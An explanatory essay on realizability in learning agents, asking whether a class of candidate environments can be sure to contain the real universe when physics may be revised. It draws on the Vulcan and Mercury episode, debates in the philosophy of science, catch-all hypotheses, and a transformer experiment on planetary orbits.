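# Which set of possible environments can be guaranteed to contain the real universe, when physics may later prove wrong

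## What does it mean for a set of environments to contain the real universe?

A learning agent is a program that takes actions, receives data, and uses the data to work out what sort of world it is in. Its designer must supply a set of candidate worlds, either as an explicit list or through the choice of a method, and the agent learns by shifting belief from some candidates to others as data arrive. Most proofs that such an agent will learn assume that the real world is one of the candidates, which learning theorists call realizability.

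In a board game, we can be sure that a set of environments contains the real one because people wrote the rules and can tell us what they are. Nobody can tell us the rules of the physical universe with that certainty. Physics has replaced its theories several times. Newtonian mechanics, the best-known example, looked final for about two centuries before relativity and quantum theory replaced it. A designer who lists the worlds that current physics allows may therefore leave out the real one. A longer list is more likely to include it, but leaves the agent with more to rule out before it can predict anything. Whether a list can be both certain to include the real universe and short enough to be useful is a question for the philosophy of science, the theory of computation and the theory of learning, and the answer depends largely on what "include" means.

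### Agents, percepts and environments

The usual formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the general form of this setting. At each time step, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The sequence of past actions and percepts is the history. For an automated observatory, an action might be to point the telescope at a patch of sky, and the percept might be a brightness reading and a score for how useful the reading was.

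An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next percept for each history and next action. Much of the reinforcement learning literature assumes that these probabilities depend only on the last percept and action, but Leike allows them to depend on the whole history. Unlike a world in the ordinary sense, an environment contains no planets or other objects, only probabilities for what the agent will receive. The model also separates the agent from the environment, although a real machine is part of the world it is learning about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys this difficulty.

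The environment class is the set of environments that the agent treats as possible. The prior is a set of weights on them, adding up to one, which expresses how plausible each environment is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then fixes how the weights change. If *M* is the class, *w*(ν) the prior weight of an environment ν, and ν(*h*) the probability that ν gives to the percepts in a history *h* when the agent takes the actions in *h*, the new weight is

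$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\rho \in M} w(\rho)\,\rho(h)}$$

Theorists call the sum in the denominator the mixture. It is an average of the predictions of all environments in the class, weighted by the prior. A Bayesian agent predicts with the mixture because it does not know which environment is the true one. The best known agent of this kind is AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, AIXI treats environments as computer programs, can give simpler programs more prior weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture.

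A "computer program" here means a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules, reading and writing symbols one at a time on a tape that never runs out. Anything an ordinary program can calculate, some Turing machine can calculate too, given enough time. An environment is computable if a Turing machine can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. Given a history, an action, a possible percept and a tolerance of, say, one millionth, the machine stops after a finite time with an answer within that tolerance. Because each machine has a finite table of rules, one can put all the machines in a single endless list and give every entry a positive weight (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on).

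An environment outside the class has, in effect, a prior weight of zero. Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it, so no history can raise a weight of zero, but enough evidence can raise a tiny positive one. Suppose an environment starts with a weight of one in a billion, and each new percept is twice as probable under it as under its rivals. After thirty percepts, its weight is about equal to its rivals' combined weight, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. After ten more, it is about a thousand times greater.

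The rule also cannot show that the list itself is bad. The new weights always add up to one, so any weight one candidate loses goes to the others. The calculation fails only if every candidate assigned the data a probability of exactly zero, which a candidate that allows for measurement error almost never does.

Stated precisely, realizability means that the true environment is in the class and has a prior weight above zero. Leike's thesis assumes this throughout, taking the data to come from an unknown source in a known countable class, meaning one whose members can be listed. Misspecification means that realizability fails.

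### A learner without relativity

Astronomy has a real example of a class that left out the truth. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had calculated, from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, that an unknown planet must be. Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier announced that the perihelion was moving faster than the known planets could explain (Ridpath 2016, *From the Editor*; history by William Sheehan and Tony Misch in the same journal issue). They accounted for 527 arcseconds a century, leaving 38 unexplained. Later work put the excess at 43. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so at 43 arcseconds a century the excess takes about three million years to add up to one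 full turn.

Le Verrier tried the explanation that had worked before and proposed "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets" inside Mercury's orbit (quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*). An amateur reported seeing the planet cross the Sun, Le Verrier named it Vulcan, and observers looked for it at one total eclipse after another. The American astronomer James Craig Watson was sure he had found it during the 1878 eclipse, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting. In 1915, Albert Einstein accounted for the excess with general relativity, a new theory of gravity that needs no extra planet.

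*Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025), following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, supplies most of what is needed to reconstruct the arithmetic of a learner in Le Verrier's position. The observed excess is 43 arcseconds a century, with a measurement error (standard deviation) of 0.5. Costa models the amount an unseen planet could add as a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 20. Under that hypothesis, the probability density of a reading of 43 is about 0.002. Under general relativity, which predicts 43 and has nothing to adjust, it is about 0.8. If Newton is right and there is no unseen planet, the reading is an error of 86 standard deviations, with a density of roughly 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁶.

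Costa then adds the failed searches, treating them as a second measurement of the planet's pull, with a result of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Given that result, the density of the 43-arcsecond reading under the planet hypothesis falls to about 10⁻¹⁸.

Now give one learner a class with only Newtonian worlds, and a second learner the same class with relativity added at a prior of one in a million. With these priors, which are chosen only for illustration, belief moves like this:

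| Hypothesis | Prior | After the reading of 43 | After the failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Class without relativity* | | | |
| Newton, known planets only | 0.99 | below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Newton, one unseen planet | 0.01 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |
| *Class with relativity* | | | |
| Newton, known planets only | 0.989999 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Newton, one unseen planet | 0.01 | 0.96 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
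| General relativity | 0.000001 | 0.04 | almost exactly 1 |

The learner without relativity becomes certain that the planet exists, and remains certain after the searches fail. The planet hypothesis fits those failures very badly, but the only alternative in the class fits the evidence as a whole far worse. After all the evidence, the learner's best estimate of the planet's pull is still about 42.5 arcseconds, so it has to treat decades of careful searching as a fluke of more than eight standard deviations. An astronomer who saw this calculation might well start to suspect the list of hypotheses, but Bayes' rule has no step for questioning the list.

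Costa draws an optimistic lesson from the episode. He argues that evidence can rule out a theory only in comparison with a rival, and that Newton's theory fell because relativity gave the data a probability some 10¹⁷ times higher. This is a fair account of the comparison once relativity existed, but from 1859 to 1915 there was no such comparison to make. Bayes' rule only compares the theories on the list, so although it eliminates wrong theories in an orderly way when the right one is included, it otherwise keeps the best of the wrong ones in place.

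How strongly the data favour relativity depends heavily on the modelling. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, used figures from the 1920s, with an observed excess of 41.6 (standard deviation 2.0) and a relativistic prediction of 42.9. The observation has a density of 0.16 under relativity and 0.0056 under a Newtonian theory with an adjustable correction, a ratio of 28.6. They left out the failed searches, which explains most of the gap between their figure and Costa's. The data favour relativity either way, and by at least 15 to 1 under any symmetric prior for the correction that favours small values over large ones. But nobody can compute any of these ratios until somebody has formulated relativity.

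Jefferys and Berger also list the other repairs that astronomers tried, including a ring of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, and a suggestion by the American astronomer Simon Newcomb that the exponent in Newton's law of gravity is not exactly 2. Newcomb's idea widens the class to include worlds that are not strictly Newtonian, but the wider class still does not contain the real universe, and other observations soon ruled out his suggestion.

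The same method had worked well for Uranus, whose orbit also disagreed with the theory. Belief shifted to an unseen planet, which turned out to be real. In both cases the learner ends up nearly certain that an unseen planet exists, and it cannot tell from the final weights which conclusion is wrong.

### Three things that "contain" can mean

The falsity of Newtonian physics does not by itself explain why the Newtonian class failed, because Newtonian physics is also false for Uranus, where the class did not fail. Asking that a class contain the universe could mean at least three different things.

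In the most ambitious sense, the class contains the real universe if some member of the class correctly and completely describes what physically exists and what laws it obeys. Such a description is what physicists usually mean by a final theory.

A class might instead contain a rule that gives the correct probabilities for everything the agent could perceive, whatever it does, without correctly describing what produces those percepts. In a comment on *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), glomerulus imagines an AI that believes it stores its memories by flipping quantum bits, when it is actually wiggling a membrane in higher dimensions that behaves like quantum bits. If the membrane behaves that way in all circumstances, the two accounts describe different physics but are the same environment, because they give the same probabilities for every percept. In glomerulus's version, the membrane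 does so only "under most circumstances", so the two accounts are different environments, though the agent may never encounter the difference.

The class might instead contain an approximation that is good enough for a stated purpose. In 1845 Le Verrier's tables predicted when Mercury would begin to cross the face of the Sun, and an observer in Cincinnati found the prediction right to within 16 seconds. Tables from the previous century had missed by 53 minutes in one case and by a full day in another. The observer thought the result miraculous, but Le Verrier, according to Sheehan and Misch, was so dissatisfied that he stopped the printing of his tables. An error that was negligible for deciding when to be at the telescope was too large for someone who wanted a theory of the orbit.

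Realizability requires correct percept probabilities, not an exact description of the physical world, because an environment is defined only in terms of histories, actions and percepts. An exact description would not be enough to derive any percept probabilities, because the agent would also need what Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis, which says how its own sensors fit into the world described.

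In another respect realizability is very demanding, because it asks for probabilities that are exactly right, and an approximation does not qualify. The reason lies in the mixture. If the true environment μ is in the class with weight *w*(μ), then μ contributes its own term to the sum, and so for every history

$$\xi(h) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(h)$$

where ξ is the mixture. A learner that gave the truth a prior of one in a thousand can never do worse than a thousandfold in the probability it gives to the whole record, even after a trillion steps. Proofs of learning draw on this fixed limit. With a near miss the limit disappears. Take a fair coin, and a class whose closest member gives heads a probability of 0.51. The learner settles on 0.51, and for most purposes that is an excellent estimate. Yet after 100,000 tosses the true probabilities will typically fit the record about half a billion times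 better than the learner's favourite does, and the factor keeps growing. The learner is wrong by one percentage point on every toss, and no amount of further data will correct it.

Most of what people call knowledge of nature is an approximation of this kind. *Some limitations of reductionism about epistemology* (2022), an essay on the blog Thinking Complete, argues that standard accounts of Bayesian reasoning do not even try to deal with approximate truth. Its example is Newtonian gravity, a powerful and accurate approximation to an underlying truth that looks very different. The criticism seems right for Bayes' rule in the form given above, which spreads belief over candidates as if exactly one of them were true and has no term for being close to the truth. The essay also says that nobody really knows how to measure how close a theory is to the truth. That is more convincing for a theory's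 picture of the world than for its predictions. As the coin example shows, one way to measure how far a prediction is from the truth is by how fast the odds against it grow, but it is much less clear what number should express how close Newton's picture of gravity comes to Einstein's.

Whether a class contains the universe therefore depends on what the class has to describe and how accurately. The class of Newtonian worlds with an extra planet contained a description of Uranus's motion that was as accurate as anyone then needed. It did not contain a description of Mercury's motion that was accurate to the precision of the instruments, or an exact description of either planet's motion.

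### How much physics can a designer build in?

The question came up in a February 2014 discussion of AI design on LessWrong, a site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Rob Bensinger argued in a post that an AI should think of itself as part of one physical world, and remarked that it should be a physicalist, meaning that it should take the world to be made of what physics describes. A reader with the username kokotajlod objected that nobody yet knows that the world is made of physics, even though it seems to be. He wrote that it would be a bad idea to hard-code a wave-particle ontology (a list of the basic kinds of thing that exist) into an AI, because things might turn out to be made of strings or branes.

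Bensinger thought it unlikely that physics would prove to be "All A Lie tomorrow", but he took the worry seriously and asked three questions about it. How much detail of the current scientific world-view can one presuppose without fear of a revolution that falls outside the AI's hypotheses? Might known physics be a high-level approximation of a mathematical structure that looks nothing like it? And how much does it matter if the world is not computable while the AI can only hypothesise computable environments?

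Bensinger gave the example of people designing an AI at the turn of the 20th century. They might have thought it safe to build "made of atoms" into their notion of the physical and let the AI think only in configurations of atoms. That AI could have described a gas or a crystal well enough, but it would have had no hypothesis about what goes on inside an atom. Bensinger argued that today's designers probably hold similar assumptions without noticing them, and that these should be hypotheses open to revision instead of fixed axioms.

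kokotajlod replied that this understated the danger. Suppose the universe is a simulation running in a universe whose rules are nothing like those of modern physics. An AI that can consider only "physical" theories would then be wrong about the most basic fact of its situation. How much this matters depends on which kind of containment is required. The AI lacks an exact description of what exists, but as glomerulus acknowledged, its percept probabilities may still be correct if the simulation runs without irregularities and nobody interferes with it. If somebody does interfere, the AI receives percepts that no hypothesis in its class explains. It must then attribute them to some astronomically unlikely accident within known physics, much as the Newtonian learner had to do with the failed searches for Vulcan.

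Both sides expected the truth to look reasonably similar to contemporary physics, but they disagreed about what to do with the remaining doubt. kokotajlod wanted to give strange hypotheses low priors and exclude none, on the ground that designers should not make an AI more limited than themselves. glomerulus argued from Bayes' rule that an AI can recover from a prior that is somewhat too high. An AI that began 99 per cent sure that the sky is orange would learn the truth as soon as it looked. But no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero.

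Bensinger accepted the arithmetic but still thought that an AI's hypotheses might have to be more restricted than a human's. "Building a self-correcting epistemology is harder than living inside of one," he wrote. Before anyone switches the AI on, somebody has to understand its prior well enough to trust it, and stranger hypotheses make this harder. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, provides a uniform way to assign weights to computable hypotheses, but it does not extend to hypotheses that no program can express. A designer who includes those has to weight them some other way, and might accidentally give slightly too much weight to something absurd.

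These are comments on a website, and none of the participants proved anything. glomerulus is plainly right on the narrow point about zero priors. But an error is "recoverable" only if the agent survives and keeps its options until the evidence arrives, and an agent that must act in the meantime may not. Two years later, Leike showed that unlucky or adversarial choices of prior make AIXI misbehave drastically, even though every computable environment has a positive weight in its class. That result supports Bensinger's worry about badly weighted hypotheses more strongly than he could in 2014.

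A designer therefore needs a class of environments broad enough to be sure of containing the real universe, even if its physics is something nobody has yet imagined. The class should also be narrow enough that the agent can learn from evidence, and that people can find prior weights that don't lead the agent astray before the evidence comes in. Each environment added for safety takes prior weight from the others, and some additions will agree with everything observed so far and differ only in what happens next.

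## Can a reasoner leave room for physics nobody has thought of?

Covering physics that nobody has imagined is worthwhile only if such physics is likely to turn up. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how likely that is, although they usually ask whether anyone should believe current theories. If today's theories may well prove wrong, a second problem is how to leave room in a set of hypotheses for something that nobody can yet write down.

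### The record of successful theories

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, because their success would otherwise be a miracle, in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's phrase. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of a dozen theories that had worked well but whose central entities, as far as anyone now knows, do not exist. The list includes phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, and the optical aether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves.

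The aether was a mainstream scientific idea. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found it. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations still describe electromagnetism, considered the aether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

Philosophers usually turn this record into an argument known as the pessimistic induction:

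1. Many past theories were successful, and later scientists rejected them along with their central entities.
2. Current theories do not differ from those theories in any way that would protect them.
3. So later scientists will probably reject many current theories too.

Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose entities still seem real, one could find half a dozen whose entities do not. Taken as a base rate, that gives a successful theory about one chance in seven that its entities will still seem real later. But Laudan introduced the ratio with "I daresay" and did not count cases, and he chose his examples because they had failed. He may not have meant to forecast anything. Oliveira (2014), in *Algumas razões para levar a sério a metaindução pessimista*, reads the argument as a sceptical challenge to realists to explain why success indicates truth. The forecast matters more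 than the challenge for choosing a set of environments, but it is the weaker part of the argument.

Moti Mizrahi (2013) objected that a generalisation about theories needs a random sample of them. He drew theories at random from reference works and found that scientists still accept most of them. His method is biased in the opposite direction, since modern reference works are more likely to include theories that survived.

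Ludwig Fahrbach (2011) used the growth of science to argue against the second premise. He estimated that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and the most successful theories have been stable throughout that time. The estimate is plausible, because if scientific output doubles every twenty years, seven eighths of all the work up to 2010 dates from after 1950. Laudan's examples come mostly from before 1950, when theories had passed far fewer tests.

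K. Brad Wray replied that growth of this kind looks the same from any date. If the same doubling time held in the 19th century, seven eighths of all scientific work done by 1890 would have dated from after 1830, and Newtonian mechanics was stable throughout that period. A physicist who used Fahrbach's argument in 1890 to show that Newtonian mechanics was safe would have been proved wrong within thirty years. Fahrbach can still correctly say that today's theories have passed more tests in absolute terms, but nobody knows how many tests are enough.

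In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers asks which individual claims will last, rather than defending whole theories. He considers a claim safe if at least 95 per cent of the relevant experts would state it as a fact, provided that the scientific community is large, international and diverse. The claim that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen easily meets this standard, but far too few physicists would state as a fact that present-day physics is final.

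In 2025 the journal Nature asked more than 15,000 researchers about quantum mechanics. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports that three quarters of the 1,101 respondents expected a more complete theory to supersede quantum theory, although most also thought elements of it would survive. One reason for this expectation is that the mathematics of quantum mechanics cannot describe gravity. Gizmodo put the response rate at 7 per cent, so people with a special interest in the foundations of physics may have been more likely to reply.

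The survey is better known for showing that physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means. The Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook approach, was the favourite of 36 per cent, and only 24 per cent of respondents thought their own favourite was correct. This disagreement mostly doesn't affect the choice of environment class, because the interpretations mostly predict the same observations. Spontaneous-collapse theories, which about 4 per cent supported, are an exception because they alter the basic equation of quantum mechanics and so change some predictions. A successor to quantum theory would also change some predictions.

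### The rivals that scientists missed

Laudan wrote about theories that scientists had accepted. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is about the scientists themselves, and what they failed to think of. His argument, the problem of unconceived alternatives, runs roughly as follows:

1. In fundamental science, researchers often settle on a theory by eliminating the rivals they can think of.
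2. Elimination finds the truth only if the true theory is among the candidates.
3. Past researchers repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day equally well, and that later scientists came to accept.
4. Present researchers are not much better at thinking of alternatives.
5. So current theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has conceived.

Stanford's main cases come from 19th-century work on heredity, where Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each overlooked kinds of mechanism that later biologists took seriously. In physics, the evidence available in 1700 fitted general relativity as well as it fitted Newton's theory, but nobody then could have listed general relativity as a candidate.

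A Bayesian learner with a fixed class does what the first premise describes, and the second premise amounts to realizability. The dispute is over the fourth premise. Science today has many more people, better mathematics and better instruments, so it might search the possibilities more thoroughly. Stanford has replied that peer review, competitive grants and very large projects favour work that stays close to accepted theory, so a bigger community need not be more imaginative. Neither side can settle this by measurement, because nobody can count the theories that have yet to be thought of.

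The third premise has more support than the forecast in the pessimistic induction, because it requires only repeated cases of the same oversight, not a count of all theories. It is also enough reason for a designer to worry, even if most known theories turn out to be right.

### What a new theory keeps

A theory that scientists have rejected may go on giving excellent predictions, and its successor can often show why. In Newtonian mechanics, the momentum of a body with mass *m* and speed *v* is *mv*. In special relativity, with *c* for the speed of light, it is

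$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} = mv\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\frac{v^2}{c^2} + \dots\right)$$

The terms after the first shrink rapidly as the speed falls, and at low speeds the formula becomes Newton's. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 29.8 kilometres a second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, Newton's formula gives a result that is too low by about five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, the result is too low by 13 per cent.

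Textbooks sometimes obtain the Newtonian formula by letting the speed of light grow without limit. Laudan found this suspicious because the speed of light is constant in relativity, but he noted that one can repair such derivations by letting the speed of the body go to zero instead, as above. His main objection was that the limit recovers Newton's numbers but not the older physics' claims about what the world contains. For example, aether theorists made claims about the aether's density and compressibility, and no limit of relativity can produce those claims because relativity has no quantity that corresponds to either.

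In 1989, John Worrall used this difference to argue for structural realism, the view that the mathematical structure of a successful theory is likely to last even if its entities do not. Fresnel thought of light as a vibration in the aether when he derived equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. Maxwell's theory yields the same equations but gives a different account of what is vibrating. Structural realism explains how Fresnel could be so successful while being wrong about the aether.

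Fresnel's equations are an unusual case because they passed into the new theory unchanged. More often, as with Newton's mechanics, the old equations survive only as approximations. Structural realism therefore supports only the hope that a class built from current physics has a member close to the truth over the range physicists have tested, whereas realizability requires a member with exactly the right probabilities. Structural realism also does not let a designer predict which parts of today's mathematics will last, or where the approximation will break down.

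More specifically, the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday life completely, within a definite range of energies and field strengths. Those laws combine the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and their non-gravitational forces, with general relativity for weak gravity. Dark matter, the inside of black holes and the first moments of the universe lie outside that range, so Carroll does not claim that physics is finished.

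His argument depends on a feature of quantum field theory, the framework in which physicists write the Standard Model. If an unknown particle could push on the electrons in a human body, the framework implies that collisions between electrons and their antiparticles could also create that particle, and that the strengths of the two processes are linked. Physicists have run these collisions and found no such particle. Any particle they have missed must therefore be too heavy to make, too short-lived to be relevant, or too weakly interacting with ordinary matter to affect anything people notice. The same reasoning limits unknown forces, since in this framework particles carry forces.

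If Carroll is right, a designer could rely on known physics for an agent that works in ordinary conditions, even while expecting a revolution in physics outside those conditions. The weak point is his reliance on quantum field theory, which implies that anything able to push on an electron can also appear in a collision. Stanford's argument applies to theoretical frameworks as well as to particles. Carroll's claim also covers only physical laws within the tested range, so it would not help if the universe were a simulation and whoever ran it decided to intervene, or if an agent built equipment that reached untried energies.

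### A place for "none of the above"

A reasoner can allow for unknown theories by adding to its list the hypothesis that all the others are false. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony discussed this catch-all hypothesis in 1970, and John Earman did so in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). The list then covers every possibility, and the reasoner can assign, say, 10 per cent of its belief to the catch-all.

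A catch-all hypothesis such as "some theory other than these" causes trouble at the first observation, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of that observation under each hypothesis. General relativity predicts Mercury's orbit, but the catch-all gives no definite prediction, since it includes theories that make the observation certain and theories that rule it out. To get a probability, the reasoner would have to average over all the unknown theories, with a weight for each, and a reasoner who had such a list would not need the catch-all.

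A small example shows how far the damage goes. Theory A has a prior of 0.6 and gives a certain experimental result a probability of 0.01. Theory B has a prior of 0.3 and gives the result 0.02. The catch-all has the remaining 0.1 and gives the result some unknown probability *x*. The total probability of the result is then

$$0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.1x = 0.012 + 0.1x$$

which could be anything from 1.2 to 11.2 per cent. Once the result is in, belief in theory A is 0.006 divided by this total, so it could be anywhere from 50 per cent down to about 5. A modest reserve for unknown physics has made nearly every number indefinite.

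The reasoner can still compare A and B. The result leaves them equally probable, whatever *x* is, because the unknown total cancels when the reasoner divides one belief by the other. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) makes the general point that real probabilities, as opposed to odds between two ideas, would ideally require a reasoner to consider every possible explanation. Odds are enough to decide which of two theories fits better, but not to decide how much to stake on either.

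Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) developed a procedure for using the catch-all and called it open-minded Bayesianism. The reasoner keeps the catch-all on the list of hypotheses and leaves its unknown probabilities as symbols. When somebody formulates a new theory, the reasoner moves some of the catch-all's prior to that theory. The reasoner then works out how probable the old data are under the new theory, and updates as if the theory had been on the list from the start.

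In the example, suppose someone proposes theory C, which gives the result a probability of 0.4, and the reasoner moves 0.02 of the catch-all's prior to C.

| Hypothesis | Prior before C | Prior with C | Probability of the result | Prior × probability | Share among named theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 30% |
| Theory B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 30% |
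| Theory C | none | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 40% |
| None of the above | 0.10 | 0.08 | unknown | unknown | none |

The new theory started with a thirtieth of A's prior and is now more probable than A. The last column, however, holds only if we assume that one of the three named theories is true. Without that assumption, belief in C could be from 8 to 40 per cent, depending on how well the unknown theories would have predicted the result. Wenmackers and Romeijn allow a reasoner either to keep the symbols in the calculation and state openly that the result is indefinite, or to leave out the catch-all and make every statement conditional on the current list.

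Neither version includes a rule for how much of the catch-all's prior a new theory should get. Earman saw that repeated carving causes a further problem, since later theories have to share what earlier ones left. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets about 0.0001. A late theory may then need far stronger evidence than an early one, only because people thought of it later. The reasoner could enlarge the catch-all again, but that step doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

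The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that old data cannot count as evidence for a theory. If an observation is already certain, its probability is 1 under every theory, and updating on it changes nothing. The movement of Mercury's perihelion would then give no support to general relativity, because astronomers had known about it for decades. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) holds instead that a proper Bayesian analysis gives old evidence considerable weight. The relevant number is the probability the theory would give the observation if nobody already knew about it. But a theorist who builds a theory partly from an anomaly may overfit the theory, and so overestimate how strongly it predicts that anomaly. In the table, the 0.4 for theory C is meaningful only if C would have given that probability without being adjusted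 to fit the result.

Physicists have used a more detailed version of the catch-all. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) concerns two ideas that go beyond the Standard Model: supersymmetry, which gives each known type of particle a partner, and grand unification, which merges three of the fundamental forces. For each piece of evidence that either idea could explain, the model adds a hypothesis that some other kind of viable theory explains it. These extra hypotheses matter a great deal because the support for an explanation depends on how plausible the alternatives are.

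Defining an unknown theory by what it explains makes the hypothesis much less indefinite, because it now has a definite connection to one piece of evidence. But somebody must name that evidence in advance, so a hypothesis that some unknown theory explains a particular measurement does not help with a kind of measurement that nobody has made. One could go further and let a hypothesis constrain some features of the world while leaving the rest open, which requires a different kind of probability theory.

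### How beliefs should change when the list grows

Taking the new theory's share from the catch-all leaves the older theories' priors unchanged. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a related general principle, reverse Bayesianism, which says that when a reasoner becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old ones should stay the same. If A was twice as probable as B before anyone had heard of C, it should still be twice as probable afterwards. The table is consistent with this rule, since A's prior is twice B's in both columns, and the result makes A and B equally probable in both.

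Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson showed that merely thinking of a new option can be evidence about the old ones, so the rule is less harmless than it sounds. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, going into a friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party. This new possibility makes an affair much less likely relative to innocent friendship, although both of those were already on the list. The same thing happened to astronomers studying Mercury, when relativity raised the probability that there was no unseen planet.

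Anna Mahtani (2021) described cases in which the rule cannot hold for every pair of old possibilities at once. In one, a guest in a flat hears singing from the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be the host, who is a man, or the landlord, who is equally likely to be a man or a woman. So the probability is 3/4 that the singer is male and 1/4 that the singer is female, a ratio of three to one. The guest then realises that there may be another tenant, also equally likely to be a man or a woman, and gives each of the three people a probability of 1/3. The ratio between host and landlord has not changed, but the probability of a male singer is now 2/3, so the ratio of male to female has fallen to two to one.

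A defender of the rule can restrict it to one way of dividing up the possibilities, such as by person. But choosing the division is difficult, because scientific revolutions often change how the possibilities are divided. Before relativity, physicists could have sorted theories by their claims about the aether. A learner that preserved the ratios between those groups would have kept relying on that classification after relativity had made it obsolete.

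*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) reaches a similar limit mathematically. It extends Bayesian updating to a reasoner whose list of possible states can change. To preserve as much of the old belief as possible, relative likelihoods may shift only when an event contains states that the evidence contradicts. The paper compares a paradigm shift to the discovery of events that are "completely non-measurable", meaning that no part of them previously had a probability. When the reasoner discovers a new dimension of the state space, the extended rule becomes trivial except in special cases, because the old beliefs contain no ratios for such events that it could preserve. Rules of this kind help most with small additions to the list of states and least with changes to the basic concepts of physics.

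A reasoner can avoid the problem by starting with a class of hypotheses so large that it contains every reasonable theory. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) does this with a universal class, in which a hypothesis *H* has prior weight 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is its Kolmogorov complexity. A theory that nobody has proposed already has a weight, which has been updated on the evidence from the start. When someone proposes the theory, they only need to find its current probability. A theory made by copying the data into a program gets a low prior weight because the copy makes the program long.

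This solves what a new theory's prior should be, provided that the class contains every reasonable hypothesis and the reasoner considers them all at once. A real machine has limited time and memory, so it has to find a promising theory before it can weigh it. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models can do this.

### Can a trained model find a law that nobody taught it?

In the most informative experiment with available numbers, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the positions of planets. The model had 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system, totaling about 20 billion tokens (units of data). Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen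 were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

The team then tested whether the model had progressed from describing the shapes of orbits, as Kepler did, to explaining them by a force, as Newton did. They trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, first using 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions were poor. For a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed.

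The true law, Newton's, makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. In five samples of simulated galaxies, the search found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, so the distance had no effect. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law in every sample.

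Part of the failure may come from the set-up. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a simple ellipse, and the model could predict orbits well without representing force. A light planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path, although the force on it depends on that mass, so the positions gave the model little information about one of the quantities it needed. But this does not explain why the formulas also missed the simple dependence on distance, which can be inferred from the orbits.

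Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained models on records of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the right ones. The models had kept what they needed to predict the next move and lost other facts about the board. So a learner can predict its usual percepts very well without having a hypothesis that will answer a new question or predict what follows an unfamiliar action.

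The orbital model was small and specialised, so the result doesn't establish a limit on larger systems. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered Newton's law from orbital data by changing a neural network's architecture. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the ordinary transformer failed, focusing on inductive biases, the kinds of pattern that a network tends to find when the data allow several. Such biases can help greatly when researchers already know what law they are looking for. For unknown physics, researchers would have to choose the bias without knowing the law.

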